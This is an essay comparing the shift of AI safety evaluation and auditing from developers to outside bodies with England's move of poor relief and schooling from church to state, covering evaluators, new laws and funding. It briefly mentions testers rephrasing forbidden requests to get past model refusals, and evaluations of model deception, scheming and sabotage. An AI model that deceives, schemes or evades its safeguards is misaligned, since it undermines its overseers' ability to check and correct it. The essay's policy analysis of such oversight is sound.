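# Moving AI evaluation and auditing out of developers: what the transfer of social services from church to state shows

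## What it means for a public function to change hands

For centuries churches ran much of the poor relief, schooling and hospital care in Europe and North America. States gradually took over the control of these services, the funding, or both. A broadly similar transfer is now under discussion in artificial intelligence. Developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do most of the safety testing themselves, and governments, nonprofits and some developers want outside bodies to do more of it.

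"Changing hands" covers several separate events. A government can make a service compulsory, run it, pay for it or inspect it, and it can do any one of these without the others. Many states, for example, have paid for schools that priests and nuns ran.

### What churches provided

The English monasteries are unusually well documented because the Crown surveyed all of them in 1535, shortly before Henry VIII closed them. *God and Mammon* (Peyton, 2025) uses that survey and earlier historians' work to describe what the monks did for outsiders. By tradition they set aside three portions of food and drink for the poor, and they gave away the leftovers from their own meals. They handed out alms, some promised in perpetuity in a benefactor's name. They provided corrodies, yearly allowances of food and drink that people often bought as security for old age. They also permanently housed people who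 lived entirely on the monastery's charity. None of this was the monks' main work, and alms took only a small share of their income. Religious communities also ran many medieval hospitals, which nursed the sick and lodged travellers and old people.

England closed its monasteries quickly. An act of 1536 dissolved every religious house with an income under £200 a year, and the last of the large monasteries surrendered in 1540.

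Schooling stayed with the churches much longer. According to *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (Ansell and Lindvall, 2013), either municipalities or the parishes of the majority church ran primary schools everywhere in the mid-nineteenth century. Fees, property taxes and religious contributions paid for them. When governments decided that every child should go to school, those with an established church often left the job to the parishes because the parishes already had the organisation to do it.

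### What developers test

Developers have a similar head start today. A new model exists on its developer's computers before anyone else can use it, and the people who trained it know it best.

Much of AI developers' in-house testing measures capability, or what a model can do. These tests focus mostly on skills that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. One common design measures uplift, the difference between what people achieve with and without the model's help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking public comment until February 2027 on a draft guide to such studies.

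Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do. A model that can deceive its user may almost never do so, or may do so mainly when deception helps it finish a task, and a capability score doesn't measure which of these is true. Developers also test safeguards, the protections meant to stop misuse. Testers pose as criminals, rephrase forbidden requests and look for wording that gets past the model's refusals and filters.

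Developers usually report the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its behaviour and risks. Some also write risk reports, in which they use the test results and their precautions to argue for a conclusion about how dangerous their models are overall.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, see weaknesses in this arrangement. Developers cannot foresee every way their systems might cause harm, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Developers also have a commercial interest in judging their models safe enough to sell, so their safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that carry out or argue for outside assessments, so they are hardly neutral about the remedy. Some evidence does support them, though. Before release,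 government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models that the developers had either missed or left unfixed after in-house testing, and the developers then fixed them.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, often for the same activity. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of the organisation behind the model. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against evidence and a stated standard. It normally includes some evaluation and verification, and it ends in a judgement about whether the developer met the standard.

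Larkfield, an invented developer, is about to release a model. Its staff set the model 200 hacking tasks, and it completes 62. They also send it 1,000 disguised requests for help with a biological weapon, and it refuses 991. Both exercises are evaluations. Larkfield publishes the two figures and adds that it tested the version customers will get.

An outside group now asks for the test logs, recounts the results and compares the model file that Larkfield tested with the one it plans to release. The counts are right and the files match. This is verification, which means checking whether claims are true. The group found all three claims true but did not judge whether 62 hacking tasks is too many.

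An auditor would start from Larkfield's own safety policy. Suppose the policy requires Larkfield to monitor every customer account for misuse if it releases a model that completes more than a quarter of the hacking tasks. Its model completed 62 out of 200, or 31 per cent, so the rule applies. The auditor goes through the monitoring records, interviews the staff who keep them, and learns that the monitoring leaves out large business customers. Larkfield fails the audit, although its tests were sound and every figure it published was true.

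A country can be strong in one of these activities and weak in another. Britain has a well-regarded government institute that tests AI models, but *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements. The government seems to agree that the work is at an early stage. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it called verification an "emerging field" and promised details of its support later.

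Audits also vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything important. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

### The outside bodies

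An external body is any evaluator or auditor that the developer does not own or run. It may be a public agency, a nonprofit or a firm, and its staff may work from outside or, as embedded evaluators, inside the developer with access to internal systems. Five such bodies come up again and again in the debate:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.
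- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026 that covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that builds tools for examining how AI models behave. Conrad Stosz of Transluce is one of the co-authors of *Frontier AI Auditing*.
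- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading models before and after their release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to NIST and evaluates models for national security risks.

Apollo Research separated from its fiscal sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It cited fast-growing demand for its evaluations and said it would also develop products, beginning with software to monitor AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Selling products gives an evaluator commercial interests of its own, which is presumably why Apollo introduced new governance rules at the same time.

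The American center's new name reflects President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, mainly of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and works against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Safety testing is therefore only part of its job, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it the center is doing now. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

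AISI is better placed, but it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. The Commons committee also stresses that AISI is not a regulator.

### Three questions about control and money

Ansell and Lindvall use "secularization" to mean the transfer of control over schools from church to civil authorities, rather than in the everyday sense of people becoming less religious. A town of devout Catholics can have a thoroughly secularized school system if the town council runs the schools. This narrower sense helps with AI, where the issue is who controls the testing. Developers could hand over that control and still care about safety as much as before, and they could keep running their own tests.

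Ansell and Lindvall compare national school systems between 1870 and 1939 on centralization, secularization, and subsidization. One can compare almost any service on the same three dimensions.

Centralization concerns which level of government is in charge. For schools, this could be the nation state, the region, or the municipality or parish. For AI evaluation, it could be an American state, a national government, the European Union or an international body. Most public testing so far is national, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with institutes similar to Britain's. But METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a California task force on cybersecurity, so other levels already have some part in it.

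The question does not cover moves within a single level of government. AISI used to belong to Britain's science and technology department. When the prime minister broke up that department in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. In Washington, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both bodies are still national, but they now answer, formally or informally, to people much closer to the head of government. Critics of the American change fear that politics will influence CAISSI's findings.

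Secularization changes who runs a service. Running a school meant appointing the teacher and deciding what the children learned. Running an AI evaluation means picking the tests, deciding whether a model has passed and controlling who can publish the results. The developer corresponds to the church and the external body to the civil authority, though the second comparison is looser. METR, for example, is a private nonprofit, so if OpenAI handed it all its testing, the work would leave the developer's control without coming under any government's. The nearest equivalent in school history would be a parish giving its school to a lay charity.

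Subsidization is public funding of private providers. In the period that Ansell and Lindvall study, almost all private schools were religious, so subsidies typically kept religious providers going. The strict equivalent in AI would be a government paying developers to test their own models. Funding independent evaluators also puts public money into private work, but it is a different policy with different beneficiaries. The AI Security Institute's research grants to outside teams, worth more than £15 million, are closer to this second policy.

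The answers can combine in many ways. A national government could order every developer to test for a fixed list of dangers and pay for the tests, while the developers still did all the testing. That system would be centralized and subsidized but not secularized. Or developers could pass the work to nonprofits funded by donations, with no government involved. People who call for "independent evaluation" often have just one of the three questions in mind, and they may disagree about the other two.

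### What a precedent can show

When a service moves, the new provider needs a legal duty to provide it, money, staff, and enough public acceptance to carry on. A historical case can reveal these requirements, the order in which they were met, and what went wrong when one was met late. The English monasteries had all closed by 1540, but the laws that set a compulsory poor rate (a local property tax for poor relief) in every parish took their final form only in 1598 and 1601. An old provider can therefore disappear long before its replacement is complete, though historians can argue about how much the poor lost in between. Anyone who plans to move AI evaluation out of developers has reason to check for a similar gap.

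The precedent cannot show that AI evaluation will end up where poor relief or schooling did. The countries that Ansell and Lindvall compare all had to decide at roughly the same time who should run mass schooling, and they settled on quite different arrangements. These choices may also not have been independent. One established explanation of compulsory schooling, which Ansell and Lindvall discuss and find incomplete, is that governments imitated the countries they regarded as models of a modern state. To the extent that this is right, a dozen countries that made the same choice may be one that decided for itself and eleven that copied it, which is much weaker evidence about what a new case would do than twelve independent decisions.

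## From voluntary practice to legal duty

A customary activity becomes a legal duty when a law names who must act and what they must do, and gives someone the power to check that they do it and punish them if they don't. England took more than sixty years to write these provisions into its poor law, and about another century to get every parish to follow them. Rules on AI evaluation have gone from company promises to statutes in a few years, but most of the new statutes require developers only to describe their testing and leave the testing itself in their hands.

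### How almsgiving became a tax

In 1536 Parliament required each parish to hold weekly collections for the "impotent" poor, meaning people too old or infirm to work, but giving was voluntary. Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, thinks this may have been the first English poor law.

Parliament then put more pressure on people who refused to contribute. Under an act of 1552, the parson would reason with them first, and then the bishop. The act of 1563 allowed the bishop to send any householder he couldn't persuade to the justices of the peace, the local gentry who ran much of county government. They could set a sum for him to pay and jail him if he still refused. Most people still chose their own contribution under this law, because the justices set an amount only for those who kept refusing.

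The act of 1572 required justices to list the poor in their area, estimate the cost of supporting them, and assess the inhabitants for a weekly payment. In law, at least, this turned alms into a tax, because the giver no longer decided the amount.

The acts of 1597-98 and 1601 put specific people in charge of poor relief in each parish. Every year the justices appointed overseers of the poor from among the parish's better-off householders, to serve alongside the churchwardens. The overseers set the poor rate and spent it on work for the able-bodied, apprenticeships for poor children, and money for those who could not work. If a ratepayer did not pay, the overseers could have his goods seized and sold. The 1601 act required overseers to submit yearly accounts to the justices and fined them 20 shillings for neglecting their duties. It also fined the justices £5 if they failed to appoint any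 overseers.

Parliament borrowed much of this from the towns. *The Early History of English Poor Relief* (Leonard, 1900) traces the first public relief organised by an English secular authority to the City of London, where the aldermen ordered collections at the church doors in 1532. The City made payment compulsory in 1547, twenty-five years before Parliament did so nationally. Leonard thinks neither the town orders nor the early statutes worked well, but they gave the drafters of the 1590s decades of failed attempts to learn from.

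### Why the law came when it did

London began its collections for the poor four years before Henry VIII closed the first monasteries, and the compulsory system of 1597-98 arrived nearly sixty years after the last one surrendered. These dates don't fit well with the idea that the state simply stepped in to replace the alms the poor lost when the monasteries closed, and neither does the evidence from other countries. As Leonard points out, most of Western Europe tried to set up public poor relief in the sixteenth century, and France passed many poor laws while keeping its monasteries.

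The closures still mattered. Between 1545 and 1549 the Crown also dissolved religious guilds, fraternities, almshouses and hospitals, some of which had done more for the poor than the monks had. But need was also growing quickly. By Boyer's account, the real wages of labourers and skilled craftsmen fell by about 60 per cent over the sixteenth century. Grain prices more than tripled between about 1500 and the 1550s and 1560s, and by about 1600 they were more than five times their level in 1500. Even if every monastery had survived, their modest alms probably could not have made up for such a large fall in wages.

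Bad harvests then pushed Parliament to act. Four in a row, from 1595 to 1598, brought famine conditions, and some of the poor starved while others rioted. In 1597 a large Commons committee that included Francis Bacon and Edward Coke considered at least thirteen bills on poor relief, rejected them all, and wrote its own. Boyer sees the resulting law as an attempt both to prevent starvation and to keep public order.

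For AI, this means the case for a new legal duty does not have to rest on developers having failed. Even if developers test as carefully as they ever have, outside checks could become more necessary because the models are more dangerous.

### A century to reach every parish

Passing the law proved easier than getting parishes to follow it. The historian Paul Slack, cited by Boyer, estimates that a third or more of parishes were regularly collecting poor rates in 1660, and that all of them were by 1700. Such figures are uncertain, but a large share of England's parishes seem to have gone two generations without regularly collecting the rates the law required.

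The law's design helps to explain this. An overseer was an unpaid amateur who had to tax his own neighbours. He usually served for a single year, after which one of those neighbours might be taxing him. The justices who supervised him had estates to run and many other duties, and they were also supposed to enforce the law against themselves.

Leonard argues that the main difficulty with poor laws had always been administering them, and that the English system lasted because of a single period of pressure from central government. In 1631, when many justices were still neglecting the poor laws, the Privy Council, the king's executive council, issued a Book of Orders that required them to hold special meetings and report what they had done. Nearly a thousand of the reports survive. Scotland and France also had poor laws, but they lacked either comparable pressure or competent local officials,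 and their laws mostly went unenforced. In 1623 the Scottish council sent its justices orders that they were unable or unwilling to carry out. The justices left the matter to the kirk sessions, the governing courts of the parish churches, so a duty the state had tried to take on returned to the church.

Leonard's evidence is weakened by its reliance on reports that justices wrote to the Privy Council while it was pressing them to act. Some Shropshire justices told the council what it wanted to hear, that no rogues or vagabonds had appeared since their first meetings. The reports also stop in 1640, shortly before the Civil War, and Slack's figure for 1660 is lower than one would expect if the improvement of the 1630s had been both general and lasting. Historians can disagree about how much the council achieved, but they agree that the statute needed enforcement.

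### Promises from AI developers

AI developers also followed voluntary practices before they had legal duties. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will look for dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. These promises and the developers' testing agreements with the British and American government institutes were voluntary, so a developer could abandon either without breaking any law.

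Two bigger promises followed in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

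The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. English householders were in roughly the same position in 1552, with the bishop in the president's role. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as Washington's answer to an alarming run of AI safety failures, and notes that a vague reference to future laws leaves room for something tougher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The crisis of the 1590s led Parliament to pass a statute, but this one has led Washington only to a promise. The governors of California, New York and Illinois had already signed their AI safety laws by then.

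The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) came six weeks later, on 9 November. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already allows very little outside testing could fairly claim to comply. A firmer passage commits the signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. Its force depends on whether the authorities have set any standards.

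The Dutch government's page lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing from both counts, although Google and Meta had signed the accord in Washington. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris text lacks teeth, and the text indeed sets no penalty for a developer that ignores it.

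### What the laws require

California's SB 53 was the first American statute to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

The act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary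 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern and adds a yearly audit. The European Union takes a different approach, in which the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and a voluntary Code of Practice details how they can meet that requirement.

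| Rule and date | Who must do what | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Role of outsiders in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, signed 29 September 2026 | Six companies should monitor their models, check their own controls and hire an external auditor or evaluator | The external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board | None | Promised, for the controls |
| Paris Call, signed 9 November 2026 | Developers that signed should disclose risks and support independent evaluation "where appropriate" | No specific body for the developers' promises | None | Promised, with wide exceptions |
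| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General enforces | $1 million per violation | Developer must disclose any |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and report critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Developer must disclose any |
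| EU AI Act, duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Office may test a model itself or appoint experts |
| EU Code of Practice, published July 2025 | Developers that signed must also bring in independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | The AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines cover the underlying duties | Required of signatories, with exceptions |
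| Illinois SB 315, disclosure filing from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Large developers must do much the same as in California, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and hire an independent auditor every year | The auditor; Attorney General enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Audit of compliance, not a test of models |

### Disclosure, audit and testing

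None of the three state laws requires a developer to have anyone outside the company test its models. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches the use of third parties, but it could apparently comply with one sentence saying that it relies on its own staff.

The duty to follow one's own framework is stronger than it first appears, because it makes voluntary commitments enforceable. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, writes in its framework that outside biologists will test every model before release. California did not require this promise, but once it is in the framework, the Attorney General can seek a fine if Larkfield skips the test. Larkfield can change the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. In this respect SB 53 resembles the act of 1563 more than the act of 1572, because the developer still decides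 what to promise, as the contributor decided how much to give. The law may even lead developers to promise less, to limit what they can be fined for.

According to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, earlier proposals in California included mandatory third-party audits. Advocates also pushed for them in New York, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither state's final law included the requirement.

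The audit requirement did survive in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Under the law, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

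Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a possible shift from disclosure to verification. That seems right, but the verification is limited. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a proper framework, followed it and published what it had to, and also assesses the company's internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the framework's danger thresholds are sensible. If Larkfield sets its threshold for hacking ability far too high and then adheres to it, an auditor could still find it substantially compliant. Larkfield also picks its own auditor, whereas an English ratepayer could not pick the overseer.

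The European rules come closest to moving testing out of developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, a category presumed to include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can do this work themselves. But under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when it needs to investigate a systemic risk or when the developer's information is insufficient. The Office can use this power only in those cases, so most testing can stay inside the company.

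The Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers that sign it to have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to doing their own assessments. A developer is exempt if its model is demonstrably about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exemption is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but it means that a shortage of them can cancel the duty to use them. Signing is also optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way.

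The penalties differ even more than the duties. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that the state laws treat as large. For a developer with revenues of $10 billion, it is 0.01 per cent, while the European maximum would be $300 million. An analysis from the California Legislature records an amendment that cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. But a developer that wants to sell to banks and governments may fear a published finding of non-compliance more than a fine from the Attorney General.

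### Who will make the law work

The English experience suggests asking who will insist on a duty after it takes effect. In Illinois, this is not yet clear. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but auditing the safety of frontier AI is too new to have many widely accepted practices. MultiState estimates that auditors have about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise.

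Government oversight of the audits also looks weak. Audit reports go, with redactions, to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Illinois General Assembly required both to review the incident reports they receive, but not the audits. Both offices could therefore leave unread an audit that found serious deviations. The Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework, but someone in that office has to read the report, understand it and decide that the case is worth bringing. The Book of Orders dealt with this problem in the 1630s by making local officials report to a council that kept following up. Illinois has required audit reports but has not yet shown that anyone will follow up on them.

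There is good reason to expect the shift to legal duty to go faster for AI, because England had thousands of parishes and there are only a few large AI developers. California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). A regulator can easily identify everyone responsible, and the companies have lawyers who track new statutes. Most of the large developers were also publishing frameworks before any law required it, so they are starting well ahead of a parish that had never collected a rate.

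States also do not each have to win compliance from scratch. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models across the country. SB 315 also lets a developer comply through an equivalent federal rule designated by the state's agency, provided that the rule includes independent audits at least as strict as SB 315's.

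This argument is convincing about how quickly developers will file their paperwork, but less so about the quality of what they file. When a parish failed to relieve its poor, anyone could see the hungry people at the church door. A shallow evaluation leaves no such visible sign, and the few people who could recognise it mostly work for the developer. Regulating only a few companies also has a drawback, because each is rich enough to argue with a legislature directly, as no single parish could. Those in charge of the parish overseers never faced this kind of resistance, which may or may not explain why the audits dropped out of the California and New York bills.

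The number of companies to regulate may not stay small, either. The California legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. If that happens, regulators will have to oversee many more companies, some of them abroad.

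## Who pays once the work has moved

When Parliament made England's parishes responsible for the poor, it gave them none of the monasteries' income. The Crown had sold most of the monastic land half a century earlier, so the parishes had to tax their own householders. Outside evaluators of AI are in a similar position. Developers keep the money that funds in-house testing, so an outside body that wants to do the same work has to find its own funding. So far this has come mostly from donors, with smaller sums from governments. Developers have also provided a good deal of free computing.

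### Where the monastic money went

In the early twentieth century, the historian Alexander Savine used the 1535 survey to estimate the gross income of all English monasteries at £161,853 a year. Three quarters came from land and rents, and most of the rest from tithes, the tenth of farm produce that people owed to the Church. Peyton puts the total at about 4 per cent of England's national income.

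After the closures this income went to the Crown. The estates brought in about £132,000 a year, roughly quadrupling royal revenue, and the gold and silver plate yielded another £75,000 when the Treasury melted it down. That would have paid for the monks' alms many times over. But Henry VIII was soon fighting France and Scotland, and selling land was the quickest way to raise cash. By 1547 he had sold two thirds of it for £812,000, and the government of his son Edward VI sold another £314,000 worth. The buyers were courtiers, nobles and above all the gentry. Peyton finds that in Devon, families who shared a surname with the buyers were still richer than comparable families well into the nineteenth century.

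The Crown could have kept enough land to go on paying the alms. Land usually sold for "twenty years' purchase", or twenty times its yearly income. A middling estimate is that the monks gave away £8,100 a year. Land yielding that much was worth about £162,000, or 14 per cent of what the two kings raised from their sales. The Crown paid pensions to the former monks and nuns, partly to reduce their opposition, but the poor who had eaten at the monastery gate had no such claim.

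Rulers in Reformation Germany made similar choices. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, collected data on monastery closures, major building projects and the careers of university graduates. In Protestant territories, new building shifted from churches towards palaces and administrative offices, and graduates moved from church posts into government ones. They attribute this to a change in bargaining power. Once a prince could choose between two churches, each had to accept less in return for its support, and the prince could take monastic wealth as part of the deal.

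Some of that wealth did continue to fund the old services. Philip of Hesse used monastic property to found the University of Marburg in 1527, and a few years later he turned the monastery at Haina into a hospital. So funding can move with the work, but in Hesse it did because the ruler chose to use it that way.

### What the alms were worth

The survey records monastic alms of about 2.5 per cent of gross income, but its commissioners counted only alms promised in perpetuity. Savine thought the true share was about twice that, and Neil Rushton and Wendy Sigle-Rushton later put it as high as 7 per cent.

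The obvious comparison is with the poor rate once it was working everywhere. The Board of Trade estimated that parishes spent £400,000 on relief in 1696, according to Boyer. A fivefold rise in prices between 1535 and 1696 is a rough but reasonable guess. One standard index rose almost fivefold between about 1500 and about 1600, and although some of that increase came before 1535, prices rose further after 1600.

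| Estimate of alms | Share of gross income | Alms a year in 1535 | The same at 1696 prices | Parish relief in 1696, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the survey | 2.5% | £4,000 | £20,000 | 20 |
| Savine | 5% | £8,100 | £40,000 | 10 |
| Rushton and Sigle-Rushton | 7% | £11,300 | £57,000 | 7 |

England's population had also nearly doubled by 1696. Per head, the parishes were spending roughly four to eleven times as much as the monks had. Comparing the spending as a share of national income gives a similar result and requires no adjustment for prices. If monastic income was 4 per cent of national income, monastic alms were between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, whereas parish relief in 1696 was slightly under 1 per cent.

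This doesn't mean the poor were four to eleven times better off. The monastic figure leaves out the hospitals, guilds and fraternities that the Crown also dissolved. *Monastic charitable provision in Tudor England* (Rushton, 2001) argues that religious houses and hospitals together gave more, and gave it more carefully, than historians had thought. The 1696 figure excludes private charity. Need had also grown as real wages fell.

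Even so, the missing items could not easily close so wide a gap. The gap supports the earlier point that monastic alms could not have kept up with need, so the Crown's sale of the land probably did less long-term harm to poor relief than it seems.

The same reasoning applies to AI developers' testing budgets. What developers now spend on safety testing reflects how much testing they chose to do. Even if all of that money went to outside bodies, one that has to check the developer's claims as well as test the model would probably need more.

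### What a tax could do that alms could not

The overseers could raise the poor rate when they needed more money, and everyone whose property was worth more than a minimum amount had to pay it. Boyer reports that spending on relief rose by 72 per cent between 1696 and the middle of the eighteenth century, although prices were falling. It peaked at 2.7 per cent of national income in 1818–20. A fixed endowment could not have paid for this growth, and donors might not have wanted to.

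But the people who paid the rate also had much control over how the parish spent it. From the late eighteenth century, votes in many parish meetings depended on how much property a person occupied, which gave large farmers most of the power. In grain-growing areas, these farmers needed many labourers at harvest and few in winter, so they laid men off and let the parish support them until spring. Through the rate, shopkeepers, craftsmen and small family farmers paid part of the large farmers' wage bill. Boyer attributes some of the growth in relief spending to this practice.

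Local funding also gave each parish a reason to push poor people onto its neighbours. Under the Settlement Act of 1662, a parish could send away a newcomer who looked likely to need relief, provided it acted within forty days. Parishes used this power selectively, mainly against single women, older workers and men with large families. All of this happened under a compulsory, tax-funded system run by public officials, which suggests that replacing donations with taxes changes who can use a service for their own interests but doesn't prevent such use.

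### Donors

METR is the clearest case of an AI evaluator that relies on donations. According to its *Updates*, METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. The money is for work that includes measuring what AI agents can do on their own, testing developers' monitoring systems, assessing companies' risks and investigating incidents. Nine months earlier, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. The new commitments are nearly five times the combined total of roughly $15 million, though they may cover several years.

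In 2023, the British government gave £100 million, then worth about $125 million, to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Private donors promised a single nonprofit more than half that amount in six months.

METR does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading developers. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, linked this to METR's role, which is to judge developers' arguments for the safety of their own models in a way that people can trust. The founder also wrote that this work is expensive because METR has to hire people who could otherwise be working for the developers.

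METR names a fairly long list of donors, including The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Other research groups depend much more on one source. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, received $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. According to Epoch AI's *Funders* page, Coefficient Giving had given it nearly $12 million over the previous year and a half.

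In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions whether this money makes evaluators independent. The paper examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that has called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that many of the members grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of its money into AI risk. People also move between these organisations, their donors and the developers. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the members, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview runs pooled funds that donate to METR.

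Evaluators that share donors can still reach correct findings. A donor who gives because AI seems dangerous might be disappointed by a reassuring result, and a developer would be disappointed by an alarming one. Readers who know about these opposing pressures can allow for them. Donors with interests on both sides are harder to allow for. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has long warned about AI risk, and nothing suggests that the investment has affected METR's work. But a rule against taking money from AI companies and their staff does not cover the companies' shareholders.

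A more basic weakness of philanthropy is that donors can stop giving. English alms depended on the giver's willingness, and over much of the sixteenth century Parliament learned how unreliable that was. An evaluator with $71 million in commitments is safe for now, but it cannot assume that the next round will be as large, especially if its donors' wealth is tied to technology shares.

### Free computing

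Developers do give METR large numbers of free tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. METR says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

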